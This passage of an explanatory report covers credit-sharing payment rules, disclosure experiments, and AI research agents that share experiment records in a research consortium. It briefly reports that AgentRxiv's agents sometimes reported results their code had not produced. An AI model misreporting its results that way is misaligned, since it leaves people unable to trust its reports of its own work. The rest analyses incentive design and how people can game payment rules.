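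These proofs assume exact scores, such as those from a program that checks mathematical proofs. In AI training, two runs of the same code give different results. Zanolini and Le measured this on a small language model that they trained for five minutes at a time. They renamed one variable in the training code, which does not affect the computation, and compared 20 runs of the renamed version with 20 runs of the original in pairs. The renamed version scored better in 8 pairs. At $100 for each reduction of 0.001 bits per byte in the model's prediction error, a rule that accepted any such win would have paid $8,480 for the new name.

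A sponsor who wants to pay for real improvements must either pay for some luck or take money from participants. When errors follow a normal distribution, a useless change can produce any score that a real improvement can, though with different probabilities. If payments are never negative and a useless change is to earn nothing on average, the payment must be zero at every possible score, so a real improvement would earn nothing either.

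Zanolini and Le collect the money in advance by charging a fee on every submission. One set of runs determines whether a submission enters the baseline. If it does, a fresh set determines what it earns, because a submission that passes a noisy test probably had some luck. In one of their simulations, paying based on the first set credited participants with 6,974 points of progress when they had actually made 3,194.

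The fee should equal what luck earns per attempt. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the measured difference between a submission and the baseline, $p_0$ the probability that a useless submission passes, and $\lambda$ the price per point. The fresh measurement of a useless submission averages zero, but the rule treats negative results as zero, which leaves an average of $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$. Each attempt therefore earns, on average,

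$$b = p_0\,\lambda\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

In their main simulation, a single run has a standard deviation of 37.9 points, and each test compares three runs of the submission with three of the baseline.

- The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $37.9 \times \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 30.9 points.
- To pass, a submission must beat the baseline by 30.9 points, about one standard deviation. A useless one does so 15.9% of the time.
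- At $31.47 per point, a useless submission that passes earns about $388.50 on average.
- Multiplying by the 15.9% chance of passing gives $61.78 per attempt.

In a simulated $20,000 challenge with no fee, someone who entered 100 copies of the baseline made $6,172 on average. With a fee of $61.78 per submission, they lost $5.48 on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. This mainly confirms the algebra, since the simulation drew its errors from the same distribution that the proof assumes. Honest participants also each paid about $124 in fees for two submissions and earned about $1,005. The fee would have to be about twice as high to guarantee that nobody gains by cutting a real improvement into pieces.

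The result depends on honest measurement, independent and normally distributed errors, and an upper limit on how noisy any submission is. The noise limit is the weakest assumption, because participants write the code and can make its results more erratic. When the 100 useless submissions were twice as noisy as planned, they made $10,036 despite the fee. Honest changes also vary in noise, and the standard deviation in Zanolini and Le's own training runs ranged from 11.1 to 111.9 points, depending on the training recipe. A fee set for the noisiest recipe would be about $422, and two submissions would cost an honest participant 84% of its average pay.

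Noise can also break the budget condition. With exact scores, each step starts at the score where the previous one ended, so the intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up. If each step is measured afresh, its starting score no longer matches the previous step's final score, and the fund ended below zero in about 35% of the simulated challenges. The sponsor could shrink all payments to fit the fund, but then a later success could reduce what earlier contributors receive. Abernethy and Frongillo's contest avoids this problem because it scores every version of the model on the same test data at the end. But to find out whether a training method works, a consortium has to train models with it. Each accepted submission in the simulation takes twelve training runs, which the rule does not pay for.

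### Credit by citation

The per-step rule doesn't pay a firm for making other firms' later changes more valuable. Suppose firm A's change is worth 1 point alone, and three later changes by other firms are worth 4 points each with A's change but would be worth 1 point each without it. At $100 per point, A earns $100 and the other firms earn a total of $1,200, including $900 they would not have earned without A's change.

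An obvious remedy is to let contributors cite the earlier work they used and to pay for each citation. Zanolini and Le prove that such payments must be small. Suppose B's submission cites A's, and let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the resulting changes in the two accounts' pay. The public record fits two explanations equally well.

- B is an independent firm that really used A's work. It will admit this only if the citation costs it no more than concealment would. If $h$ is the expected penalty for hiding a real debt, then $\Delta_B \geq -h$.
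- B is A's own second account, and the citation is false. To keep this from paying, the two accounts' combined gain must not exceed $f$, the cost of making a false claim. So $\Delta_A + \Delta_B \leq f$.

Together these give $\Delta_A \leq h + f$. If hiding a debt costs an expected $50 and a false citation costs $30, a citation can bring A at most $80, even if A's work was worth millions to B. If lying is free, a citation can bring A nothing. The proof doesn't depend on when the payments take place or who funds them, so a cleverer schedule wouldn't raise this limit.

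Zanolini and Le list four ways around the limit. A consortium can look for concealed reuse and penalise it, which raises $h$. It can require a deposit with each citation and keep the deposit if the claim proves false, which raises $f$. It can have someone certify who built on whom, so that the two explanations can be told apart. Or it can pay for something it can observe and ignore what contributors say.

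A payment rule has to measure something that is hard to fake. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents jointly document routes into websites' internal interfaces. The system measures how much each update changes the record of a route, and divides part of the income among all past contributors in proportion to their changes. Contributors therefore keep earning after others improve their work. But the system measures the size of a change rather than its usefulness, and the paper acknowledges that somebody could inflate their share with many small, redundant updates. The system's only defence so far is to ignore updates below a minimum size.

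### Royalties from removal tests

Zanolini and Le's own version of an observable payment is a royalty based on removing changes and scoring what is left. Take a system that contains A's change and a later one by B. It scores 0 with neither change, 1 with only A's, 1 with only B's, and 5 with both. The combination is worth

$$5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 3$$

points more than the two changes are worth separately. This surplus is their interaction. Under the per-step rule, A earns $100 and B, which came second, earns $400. B then pays A half the value of the interaction, $150, and both end up with $250. Neither firm has to declare anything, because all four numbers come from running the scorer.

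This result matches the Shapley value, the best-known method for dividing a joint gain. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it, put the contributors in every possible order, note how much each one adds to those before it, and take the average. For $n$ contributors, if $v(S)$ is the value of a group $S$ and $P_i$ is the set of those who come before $i$ in a given order, the value for $i$ is

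$$\frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \right].$$

A adds 1 point if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 2.5, and so does B. The shares are equal only because each change is worth 1 point alone. The Shapley value divides only the interaction equally. If B were worth 2 points alone and the pair 6, the interaction would still be 3, but A's share would be 2.5 points and B's 3.5.

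A royalty of half of each interaction also makes the order of arrival irrelevant. Under the per-step rule, the firm that comes second collects the whole interaction, so each has a reason to wait for the other. A participant can also exploit the per-step rule by splitting a change into parts and submitting each when it combines best with other people's work. Suppose a change is worth 5 alone, loses 3 in combination with a rival's first change and gains 2 in combination with the rival's second. Submitted whole, it earns at most 5. If its owner submits the conflicting part before the rival's first change and the helpful part after the second, the rival bears the loss of 3, the owner collects the gain of 2, and the owner's total is 7. Zanolini and Le prove that half of each interaction, whether positive or negative, is the only royalty of this kind that removes every such opportunity.

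The later contributor, not the sponsor, has to pay the royalty. Otherwise somebody could split a change worth 6 into two halves that are worth 1 each alone and 6 together, submit them under two names, and collect an extra $200 for an interaction they created. If the later contributor pays, one of their accounts is just paying the other, and they gain nothing.

Sharing negative interactions takes back pay from contributors whose ideas are superseded. Suppose A's method is worth 4 alone and B's later method is worth 6. A's code stays in the system but adds nothing once B's is there, so the two together are also worth 6. The interaction is $6 - 4 - 6 = -4$, and A has to give B $200 of the $400 it has already earned. A royalty that counts only positive interactions never takes back earlier pay, but contributors can still make some gains from cutting and timing. Zanolini and Le prove that no royalty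 based on pairs of changes can avoid both problems.

| Case | Score with A's change, B's change, both | Per-step rule | Half of positive interactions | Half of all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The changes help each other | 1, 1, 5 | A $100, B $400 | A $250, B $250 | A $250, B $250 |
| B finds a better method that makes A's redundant | 4, 6, 6 | A $400, B $200 | A $400, B $200 | A $200, B $400 |
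| B adds 2 points of its own to a renamed copy of A's method | 4, 6, 6 | A $400, B $200 | A $400, B $200 | A $200, B $400 |

The last two cases produce the same scores, so no rule based on those scores can treat them differently. Paying B $400 seems reasonable if B found a method worth 6 on its own, but not if two thirds of its submission is A's work under another name. The gentler royalty limits the damage, but B can still hide its reliance on A's work. If B's addition depends on A's method, B can include a copy of that method in its submission, and removing A's original will then appear to make no difference.

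Removal tests also can't show whether B learned anything from A. In the earlier example of three firms, A's training method helped B find a better one. If A's method were still there to remove, a removal test would show a negative interaction, because the two methods do the same job. The royalty can therefore reward A for work that others combine with their own, but it can't reward A for an idea that led a rival to something better, which persistent credit was supposed to do.

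The link with the Shapley value also fails when changes interact in groups larger than two. Suppose three changes are worth 1 point each, any two are worth 2, and all three are worth 9. Removal tests on the full system would give an interaction of 6 for every pair ($9 - 2 - 2 + 1$). After all royalties, the first contributor would have $700 and the other two $100 each, whereas the Shapley value would give each $300.

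Even for pairs, the tests may be impossible or very expensive. Later work often relies directly on earlier work, and when Zanolini and Le deleted the earlier part in one public challenge, nothing that remained would run. Where removal does work, noise affects all four scores. Zanolini and Le calculated that detecting an interaction worth 1% of the score would take about 132 runs of their small model. They also predicted a clearly positive interaction for one pair of changes, but 40 runs gave an estimate of 70.7 points with a 95% interval from −13.5 to 154.8, so the prediction failed. At $100 per point, the royalty would have been about $3,500, but the data were consistent with anything from nothing to about $7,700. A frontier developer could hardly repeat a full training run dozens of times to settle one payment, so it would have to test on small models and hope that the interaction was similar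 in large ones.

### What a consortium can do that an open challenge can't

A consortium of a few large companies avoids some of the difficulties because it knows who its members are, can write penalties into a contract, and can give referees access to code and records.

Knowing who the members are helps most against fake identities, which can distort Shapley payments if they are calculated per name instead of per change. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with two firms whose data are valuable only in combination, so each receives half. If one firm splits its data between two names, and all three pieces are necessary, each name receives a third and that firm collects two thirds. They prove that exact Shapley payments to names can't prevent this, but that trusted identities, reliable records of where data came from,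 or checks on who controls each account make it preventable. By their formula, one of five indispensable members could raise its share from a fifth to a third by adding one name. A consortium agreement would therefore have to treat a company and its subsidiaries as one member.

Burnat and Davidson also partly defend against copies by grouping identical and very similar submissions before dividing the money. In tests on synthetic data, submitting duplicates and near-duplicates under extra names multiplied a cheater's pay by 1.74 under the ordinary Shapley value, but by only 0.96 with grouping. The defence works only if the organisers recognise the copies, which is probably easier with duplicated data than with a training method that a competent engineer has rewritten.

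A contract can also replace the submission fee. If members must pay whenever a fresh measurement is negative, a useless change earns nothing on average, however noisy its code is, so the awkward limit on noise is unnecessary. Zanolini and Le rejected this for open challenges because a participant in debt can abandon the account. In one of their calculations, a deposit large enough to prevent that was about $3,260 per accepted step, roughly twice what the step earned. A company with assets and a signed contract can't disappear so easily, but it would have to accept that it will sometimes owe money for a genuine improvement.

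The limit on citation payments also loosens. If everyone knows that A and B are separate companies, B can't be A's second account, and that half of the proof no longer applies. But if the consortium pays for citations out of common funds, two members can still agree to cite each other. If B has to pay instead, it has a reason to deny the debt, so the consortium needs audits. Suppose admitting a debt costs B $150 and audits uncover one in five concealed debts. The penalty for concealment then has to be at least $750. Finding the debts may be harder than setting the penalty, since an auditor can search B's code for A's method but can't easily tell where B's researchers got an idea.

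Referees could certify who built on whom. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Shapley value to contributions that depend on earlier ones, counting only the orders in which each contribution follows those it depends on. This handles copies well, since a copy always comes after the original and adds nothing to it. But it does little to reward work that makes later work possible. If B's change can't exist without A's, only one order remains, and A receives just what its change was worth alone, as under the per-step rule. Burnat and Davidson add that the method doesn't check whether the reported dependencies are true. Referees who certified the dependencies would therefore know whom to pay but would still have to judge how much. A consortium could limit the resulting disputes by using a formula to pay for measured gains and keeping a smaller fund for referees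 to award to superseded work.

Another approach lets contributors set the price themselves. *Rewarding Sequential Innovators* (Hopenhayn, Llobet and Mitchell, 2006) studies inventions that replace one another when only the inventor knows how good an idea is. In its scheme, an inventor commits at the start to a maximum price for selling its rights to a later inventor, and pays a larger fee for a higher maximum. The next inventor must pay that price and buy a contract of its own. In a consortium, firm A might pay $1 million for a maximum price of $5 million. Firm B would then owe A up to $5 million when B's method replaced A's in the baseline, and nobody would have to measure how much B had learned from A. A firm that expected nobody to want its idea would have little reason to buy a high maximum. However, if B's improvement were worth less than A's price, B might use it privately instead of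 submitting it.

A consortium that wants its members to keep competing has a reason to pay them in money or compute rather than in exclusive use of the results. In *Rewarding Duopoly Innovators*, Hopenhayn and Mitchell (2011) model two competing firms that build on each other's innovations and are rewarded with exclusive rights. Rights promised to one firm reduce what the other can have. In their model, even the best policy for encouraging innovation eventually gives one firm nearly all the rights.

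All these rules reward contributions that succeed, but a consortium may also have to pay members whose research fails. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2024) shows this for partners under contract. In Wu's model, each partner divides its effort between an idea that may not work and ordinary business with a steady return, and the project ends at the first breakthrough. The partners put the right amount of effort into research if and only if those who don't make the breakthrough end up exactly as well off as they would have been from their ordinary business.

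Suppose three partners each earn 10 a year from ordinary business, and a breakthrough would raise their joint income to 60 a year. The partner who makes the breakthrough should receive 40 and the others 10 each. If each gets 20, they give up on the idea too soon, because each would rather let the others do the research. If the winner takes all 60, they pursue a failing idea for too long, because each is afraid that another will succeed first. The winner's share doesn't affect the result as long as the losers get the right amount.

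Wu's contract requires partners to know who made the breakthrough, but not to observe each other's effort. If they can't tell who made it, or would rather not single anyone out, they can base part of the payment on how much effort each was making when the breakthrough came. If partners have different amounts to invest, the contract can make each one's guarantee proportional to its resources. The contract fails when the same effort is more productive for one partner than for another, as is probably true of frontier developers. The model also doesn't cover what A should receive when B improves on A's work, because the project ends with the first breakthrough. It does suggest that a consortium should compensate a member for what it gave up to pursue a losing line of research, and pay it no more than that.

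The rules that pay for gains in the baseline's score would pay A nothing when firm C uses A's method in a separate branch. *Security Incentivization* (2026) discusses a bonus scheme for software developers that covers this case, because anyone who fixes a component shared by several applications collects a reward from each of them. The scheme follows the principles that define the Shapley value, but what each developer earns depends heavily on how they divide their work into separate changes. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes credits that build up whenever a log records that a contribution was used, for instance when a contributed test catches a fault in a model update. A contract could convert the credits into money. Under either scheme, A could keep earning from C's branch after B's method replaced A's in the baseline, provided that C kept an honest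 log and let somebody inspect it.

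## Controlled experiments on when results are disclosed

Besides a payment rule, a consortium needs a rule for when members disclose their results. Immediate disclosure lets members build on one another's work sooner, but they may put less effort into ideas that rivals can copy. They may also crowd onto one approach, as participants can in Banerjee and colleagues' model. Researchers have looked for these effects by giving comparable groups the same problem under different disclosure rules.

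### A programming contest under three disclosure rules

The experiment closest to a consortium's choice is a two-week programming contest that Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) describe in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They ran it on TopCoder, a commercial contest platform. Entrants worked on a problem from Harvard Medical School, writing programs to identify which gene segments make up a genetic sequence. An automatic test ran each program on 100,000 sequences and combined its speed and accuracy into a score. Entrants could improve a program gradually, much as AI developers improve a training method, but they could learn its score only by submitting it.

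In all, 733 people from 69 countries signed up. Slightly under half were professionals and the rest were students. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by their ratings from earlier contests, took them three at a time from the top, and randomly placed one of each three in each of three groups. The groups therefore had similar ability and almost the same size (244 or 245 people). Each competed separately under its own rule:

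- Disclosure at the end: entrants saw each other's scores and ranks but not their code, and could not communicate.
- Immediate disclosure: every submission appeared at once with its code, score and author, and anyone in the group could reuse it.
- Mixed: the first week followed the closed rule. All the code from that week then became visible, and the second week followed the open rule.

Each group competed for $1,000 in prizes a week. Under disclosure at the end, the top five entrants shared all of it, with $500 for the winner. Under immediate disclosure, the top five shared only half, with $250 for the winner, and the other half went to people whose earlier work they had used. Entrants listed the submissions they had drawn on and estimated what percentage of their solution came from each. The organisers ranked the earlier contributors by the sum of the percentages that the top five had given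 them.

This was a form of persistent credit, because a superseded submission could still earn money. Naming a source cost the winners nothing, so they had no reason to hide whose work they had used. But they also had little reason to estimate carefully how much they had relied on it, and two friends could have credited each other.

| | Disclosure at the end | Mixed | Immediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
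| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times someone opened another entrant's code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (scale of 0 to 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that the top tenth reached | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Under immediate disclosure, 14% of the group submitted something, compared with 19% under disclosure at the end. That gap is weak evidence by itself, since a simple test on the two counts gives about an 11% probability of a difference at least this large by chance. The drop in effort among those who took part is clearer. They made 3 submissions each instead of 6.9, and reported 10 hours of work instead of 14.1. (The article prints 3.9 submissions, but 99 submissions from 33 people is 3.) Hours are probably the better measure of effort, even though only 60% of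 people reported them. Submissions can fall for other reasons, since someone who can read other people's code needs fewer trials of their own, and some entrants may have delayed submitting to avoid helping rivals.

Disclosure may not be the only cause of this drop. The open group's winners also received half as much, so a strong programmer had less to gain from coming first, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of showing the code. A consortium that paid persistent credit out of a fixed budget would also combine disclosure with smaller rewards for the latest improvement, because part of the budget would go to earlier contributors.

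Despite putting in less effort, the open group produced the best program by a wide margin, with less than a third as many submissions as the closed group. Of its 33 active entrants, 30 opened other people's code, and they looked at an average of 34 submissions each. Early and high-scoring submissions got the most views. The open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's, so the benefit went mainly to the top scorers, but the best score matters more than the median for a shared baseline.

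But the experiment had only one group per rule. Members of an open group influence one another, so a single very good early submission could have raised the scores of everyone who copied it. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring, because they fell between those of the other two groups on participation, submissions, variety and best score. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that early disclosure generally produces better solutions for less work. They regard the trade-offs as the finding that should apply in other settings.

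### Did everyone converge on one approach?

To measure variety, three experts with doctorates identified ten basic techniques in the submitted programs, and Boudreau and Lakhani counted each distinct combination of techniques as an approach. The open group tried 19 approaches and the closed group 27. The open group's submissions were also more concentrated, as if divided equally among about 7 approaches, compared with about 10 for the closed group. Scores in the open group tended to rise together, close to the best score so far, whereas scores in the closed group rose and fell independently.

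Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the approaches by the best score anyone achieved with each. Every submission in the open group used an approach from the top half, while the closed group spent much of its extra effort on approaches that never did well.

Variety fell partly because there were fewer submissions. The open group tried 19 approaches in 99 submissions, more than twice as many approaches per submission as the closed group. Immediate disclosure therefore concentrated the work without stopping people from trying new combinations. A consortium might recover some of the lost variety by getting more members to take part.

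### Paying to build on someone else's work

Consortium members may be able to see a method without being free to use it. Two laboratory games tested what happens when players can see one another's inventions but may have to pay to build on them.

In *Patents and the Regress of Useful Arts* (2009), Torrance and Tomlinson had first-semester law students play a 30-minute business game in groups of five. Players invented products by arranging up to five symbols in a row. The value of a sequence depended on the shorter sequence it began with, so a good short sequence gave players a head start on a longer one. In one version, players could patent sequences, sell licences and sue each other. In another, they could also choose to make an invention free for everyone. In a third, the commons version, nobody could own an invention. Eight groups played each version.

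On average, groups invented 84 different products with patents, 77 when they could choose between patents and free use, and 103 in the commons. The commons did not differ significantly from patents (p = 0.128), and its difference from the version with a choice was barely significant (p = 0.046). Groups in the commons made 659 products in total, including repeats, compared with 316 under patents, and players finished with more than five times as much game money. These larger gaps probably reflect how freely players could copy valuable products rather than how inventive they were. Tomlinson and Torrance later repeated the comparison with experts in patent law and open innovation, in *Patent Expertise and the Regress of Useful Arts*. They again found differences in productivity, but no significant difference in the rate of innovation.

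A word game gives stronger evidence on royalties. For *Intellectual Property Rights Hinder Sequential Innovation* (2015), Brüggemann, Crosetto and colleagues recruited 192 people in Göttingen and divided them into 48 groups of four. Over 25 rounds, players bought letters and used them to create three-letter words or extend any existing word by one letter. As in Scrabble, each letter had a value, and whoever made or extended a word earned the value of all its letters. In half the groups, players could charge a fee of up to the full value of the letters they had added.

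Suppose one player makes "cat", worth 5 tokens, and sets a fee of 60%. A second player who extends it to "chat", worth 9, pays the first player 3 tokens (60% of 5) and keeps 6. The second player can then set a fee on the letter "h", and anyone who extends "chat" has to pay both players. The fee is therefore a royalty, set by the earlier contributor, that continues after a better word has replaced the original.

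Groups without fees created 41% more value than groups with fees when players could not chat with each other, and 33% more when they could, though the second difference is less certain (p = 0.094). Players bought about as many letters with fees as without, so the prospect of royalties did not make them invest more. But they built less on each other's work when there were fees. Where players could not chat, they made an average of 4.7 extensions for each three-letter word without fees and 3.4 with them. Players in groups with fees also extended words they had started themselves more often.

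Letting players chat made no significant difference to the value groups created. Brüggemann and colleagues had expected players to use the chat to agree on low fees, but only 5 of the 12 groups that had both fees and a chat box discussed the game at all.

These results show a drawback of royalties, but the game could not test their main benefit, which is encouraging people to share inventions they would otherwise keep secret. Every word became public as soon as a player earned anything from it, so nobody could profit from a secret invention. The game also made building on others' work unusually profitable. It paid the second player 9, before the fee, for turning "cat" into "chat", whereas a per-step rule would pay only 4. A consortium could limit the harm by setting the royalty rate itself instead of letting each contributor choose, but the experiment did not test that.

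### AI agents that share a record of their experiments

In tests with AI research agents, no prize depends on keeping a result secret, so the tests show how much shared information is worth when nobody has a reason to withhold it. This helps estimate how much a consortium could gain if it solved its incentive problems.

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) made an early comparison in *AgentRxiv*, using models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Their agents wrote papers on how to prompt a small language model to solve mathematics problems. The model initially solved 70.2% of a set of 500 problems. Over 40 papers, agents that consulted five earlier papers each time raised this to 78.2%, while agents that could not see their earlier papers reached at most 73.8%.

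This result mostly shows that a system benefits from remembering its own work. To test sharing between laboratories, Schmidgall and Moor let three such systems read one another's papers. Their best method solved 79.8% of 500 problems, but together the systems wrote 120 papers and cost three times as much as a single system. A fairer comparison is the average per system, which was 78.7% for the three that shared and 77.4% for three others that worked alone, a difference of six or seven problems. The systems also sometimes reported results that their code had not produced, so people had to check the code before accepting a score.

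Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, compared AI agents working with and without a shared record of earlier attempts. The agents tried to improve a program that trains a small language model in ten minutes. Each version started from the same program and made 200 attempts. In the main version, ten agents each specialised in a different part of the program, such as the model's design or the training schedule. Before each attempt, an agent saw a selection of earlier ideas, code changes, scores and failures from the record. In the version without the record, agents saw little more than the best score so far.

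| Agents | Record of earlier attempts | Improvements found | Fall in prediction error | Effective number of different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | Shared | 16 | 0.73% | 135 |
| Ten specialists | None | 3 | 0.33% | 122 |
| Ten with identical instructions | Shared | 10 | 0.60% | 41 |
| One generalist | Its own | 14 | 0.52% | 62 |

The specialists without a record found nothing new in their last 125 attempts. Specialists with the record built on one another's work. Ning and colleagues could trace 12 improvements to an earlier attempt in the run, and 10 of those earlier attempts came from a different specialist. A single agent with its own record also did better than ten specialists with none, though it took about eight times as long as the main group to make its attempts.

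Much of the benefit came from information about limits and failures. The best program already took almost all the time allowed for evaluation, and only agents with the record had this information. Without the record, 61.5% of attempts ran over the limit, compared with 19% in the main version. A consortium whose members shared only their successes would miss this benefit. But Ning and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences in the table could be due to luck.

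Isolated agents also waste effort by duplicating each other's work. In one test in *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents worked without seeing each other's results. Five made the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and the group used about a third of its budget on duplicates. The agents that outperformed the starting program then went in different directions and produced incompatible versions, so the group could not combine their gains. The test was shorter than the runs with sharing, so the final scores are not directly comparable.

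*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents with and without access to their own work on earlier, related tasks. Access improved results on a fixed budget across five AI models, but only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept a substantial advantage under stricter controls, including one that matched the number of candidate solutions. Having access to earlier work evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent can use it well, and the same is probably true of companies that receive a rival's results.

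### When agents crowd together

In Ning and colleagues' test, sharing did not reduce variety. The effective number of ideas in the table, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread, was slightly higher with the record than without it. Among the versions with ten agents, variety fell sharply only when all ten had identical instructions. The measure compares the wording of proposals, so it may count one idea worded in two ways as two ideas. Still, the result suggests that researchers can share everything and keep exploring different directions if each has a different job.

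*Athanor* (2026) gives an example of agents without that division. Four AI agents worked together to improve a language model through further training, with 447 datasets to choose from. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same dataset as their largest source, and none ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. Attempts to make the team's work more varied failed, and by the fourth day all four were refining one model. The agents could read each other's files from the beginning, so the episode doesn't show how much sharing contributed to their similar choices. *Athanor* instead points to earlier evidence that agents with the same underlying model, tools and information tend to make the same choices.

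Rival companies have different staff, data and models, so they would probably converge less than four copies of one agent. They could lose some of that advantage if they all relied on the same AI system for their research.

### From contestants to companies

The largest prize in Boudreau and Lakhani's contest was $500 a week. A contestant who revealed a good idea risked losing a few hundred dollars and some prestige, while a frontier developer could lose customers worth billions. Early disclosure would therefore probably reduce a company's willingness to contribute by more than it reduced the contestants' effort. It might have less effect on the total amount of research, because a contestant who lost interest could stop, while a developer needs better models for its own products whether or not it contributes to a consortium.

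Companies can also hide results more easily than the contestants could. Contestants had to submit a program to learn its score, so under immediate disclosure they could not test an idea without revealing it. A developer can run tests in its own data centre and submit a successful method months later or not at all. These experiments didn't give people that option, so they can't show whether members of a consortium would obey an immediate-disclosure rule.

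The contest lasted two weeks and the laboratory games less than two hours, which is too short to show whether a group that had settled on the wrong approach would later find a better one, or whether rivals would learn to trust each other. Copying was also easy, since an entrant could open someone else's program with one click and run it on an ordinary computer. A new training method for a frontier model may take weeks of work and a lot of computing power to reproduce, which would delay the benefits of disclosure.

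### Keeping several branches alive

Convergence doesn't always hurt results. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found that early progress and a focused search were associated with better final results, but variety among solutions was not. Always building on the best version so far tended to work better when improvements were plentiful, while searching more broadly tended to work better when they were rare. Boudreau and Lakhani similarly suggest disclosing results early when people already know the best approach to a problem, and at the end when varied experiments are especially valuable.

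A consortium with several branches has more to lose from convergence than these experiments can measure, because each experiment used a single score, and an approach that lost on that score counted as a dead end. In the three-firm example, C would have had nothing to adopt if everyone had moved to B's line of work before A finished its method.

A consortium could preserve variety without keeping results secret by giving each branch a different task, as Ning and colleagues did with their specialists. It could also point participants to neglected work. *Agora* (2026), a system for sharing research among many participants, recommends both the leading results and branches that few have explored.

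A consortium could also delay disclosure, as Boudreau and Lakhani's contest did for its mixed group. After a week of separate work and a week of sharing, that group had tried almost as many approaches as the closed group, and its best score was 12 points higher than the closed group's. It also had the highest median score of the three groups. Its best program scored 17 points below the open group's, perhaps because entrants had only one week to build on each other's code. Branches in a consortium could work privately for a fixed period and then reveal everything at once. A longer private period would let members develop more independent ideas, but they would also duplicate more work. The contest gives little guidance on how long that period should be, because only one group tried this timetable, with the change at the halfway point.

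## Public challenges in which each improvement becomes the shared baseline

Boudreau and Lakhani's contestants could read one another's code for two weeks at most. Several public challenges have run longer, some for years, under a similar open rule: when somebody beats the best score, the organisers publish the new version and everyone may build on it. A consortium with a shared baseline would work in much the same way. These challenges have no comparison groups, so they can't show whether another rule would have produced more progress, but they leave dated records of who improved what and by how much.

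### From one accepted version to the next

In late May 2026, the company Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail, a challenge to design a cheaper circuit for one part of an attack that a future quantum computer could make on Bitcoin's and Ethereum's digital signatures. A circuit's score is the number of quantum bits (qubits) it needs at its widest point, multiplied by the average number of costly operations, called Toffoli gates, that it carries out. Lower scores are better. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, who include organisers and leading participants, describe the loop:

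1. A participant chooses a published circuit as a base.
2. The participant changes it, by hand or with AI coding agents, and runs inexpensive tests.
3. The participant submits the result to an evaluator that nobody can alter. It runs the circuit on 9,024 test inputs and checks both the answers and whether the circuit leaves behind anything that would spoil the rest of the computation.
4. If the circuit passes and improves on the record, the challenge publishes its code, score, author and declared AI model.
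5. Other participants adopt the whole circuit, or only the part they can use, and start again.

In about eight weeks, more than 100 participants made over 400 accepted improvements and cut the score by 86.1%, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion. Google researchers had reported a circuit that scored about 2.99 billion, without publishing its design, though it solves a slightly different version of the task from the challenge circuit. A later submission lowered the challenge score to 1.259 billion.

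Participants could start from circuits other than the current best, including ones with a different balance of qubits and gates, or worse ones that let them escape a dead end. Many kept their own branch when someone set a new record and adopted a public improvement only if it suited that branch. The challenge also had separate tracks for circuits with few qubits and circuits with few gates. One branch cut the qubits from 2,715 to 825 but needed 489 million gate operations. Its headline score was about 270 times that of the best circuit, and far worse than the score of the circuit everyone had started from. It could still be the most useful design for a machine with few qubits, much as firm C in the three-firm example had a use for a method that the baseline had dropped.

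Of the 826 submissions up to 26 July, the service recorded 412 as accepted, 253 as rejected and 161 as failed. Participants also logged what they had assumed and what went wrong in failed ideas, so that others could try them again once the circuit had changed. But the public archive omits experiments that people never submitted, branches they abandoned and private sessions with AI agents, so nobody can work out how many attempts each success took. A consortium that wants to keep its members from repeating one another's failures would have to require or reward reports of failure, because a payment for raising the score gives nobody a reason to write them.

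### Who built on whom

Long and colleagues read the code of 400 accepted changes and sorted them by type. About 61% removed redundant work, mostly by restricting arithmetic to the digits that affect the result. Only two replaced an underlying algorithm. The rare structural changes tended to come with much larger improvements, and they made possible many of the small refinements that followed. In several cases when progress stalled, someone other than the person who had made the preceding improvements restarted it, and some of these people had only just joined.

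One of the most important ideas came from outside the challenge. Researchers had published a way to record the steps of a calculation compactly and replay them, and another researcher, André Schrottenloher, adapted it to this kind of circuit in a paper published days after the challenge began. Long and colleagues found no sign that any AI agent had made the connection independently. After the paper appeared, agents quickly implemented and refined the method, and the circuit shrank from about 2,002 qubits to 1,168. A per-step rule would have paid the participants who implemented the idea but not the researchers who came up with it.

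The NanoGPT speedrun has a longer history. Its participants try to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and August 2026 they cut it from 45 minutes to about 40 seconds in 92 records, according to Zanolini and Le. The median improvement was 1.2%.

The third record introduced Muon, a new rule for updating a model's weights, and cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, as *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) shows. Zanolini and Le found that 11 later records changed or reused Muon, 10 of them set by other people. Muon also proved useful outside the challenge, which no payment based on the speedrun's score could have reflected. *Aster* (2026) reports that the developer of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with Muon.

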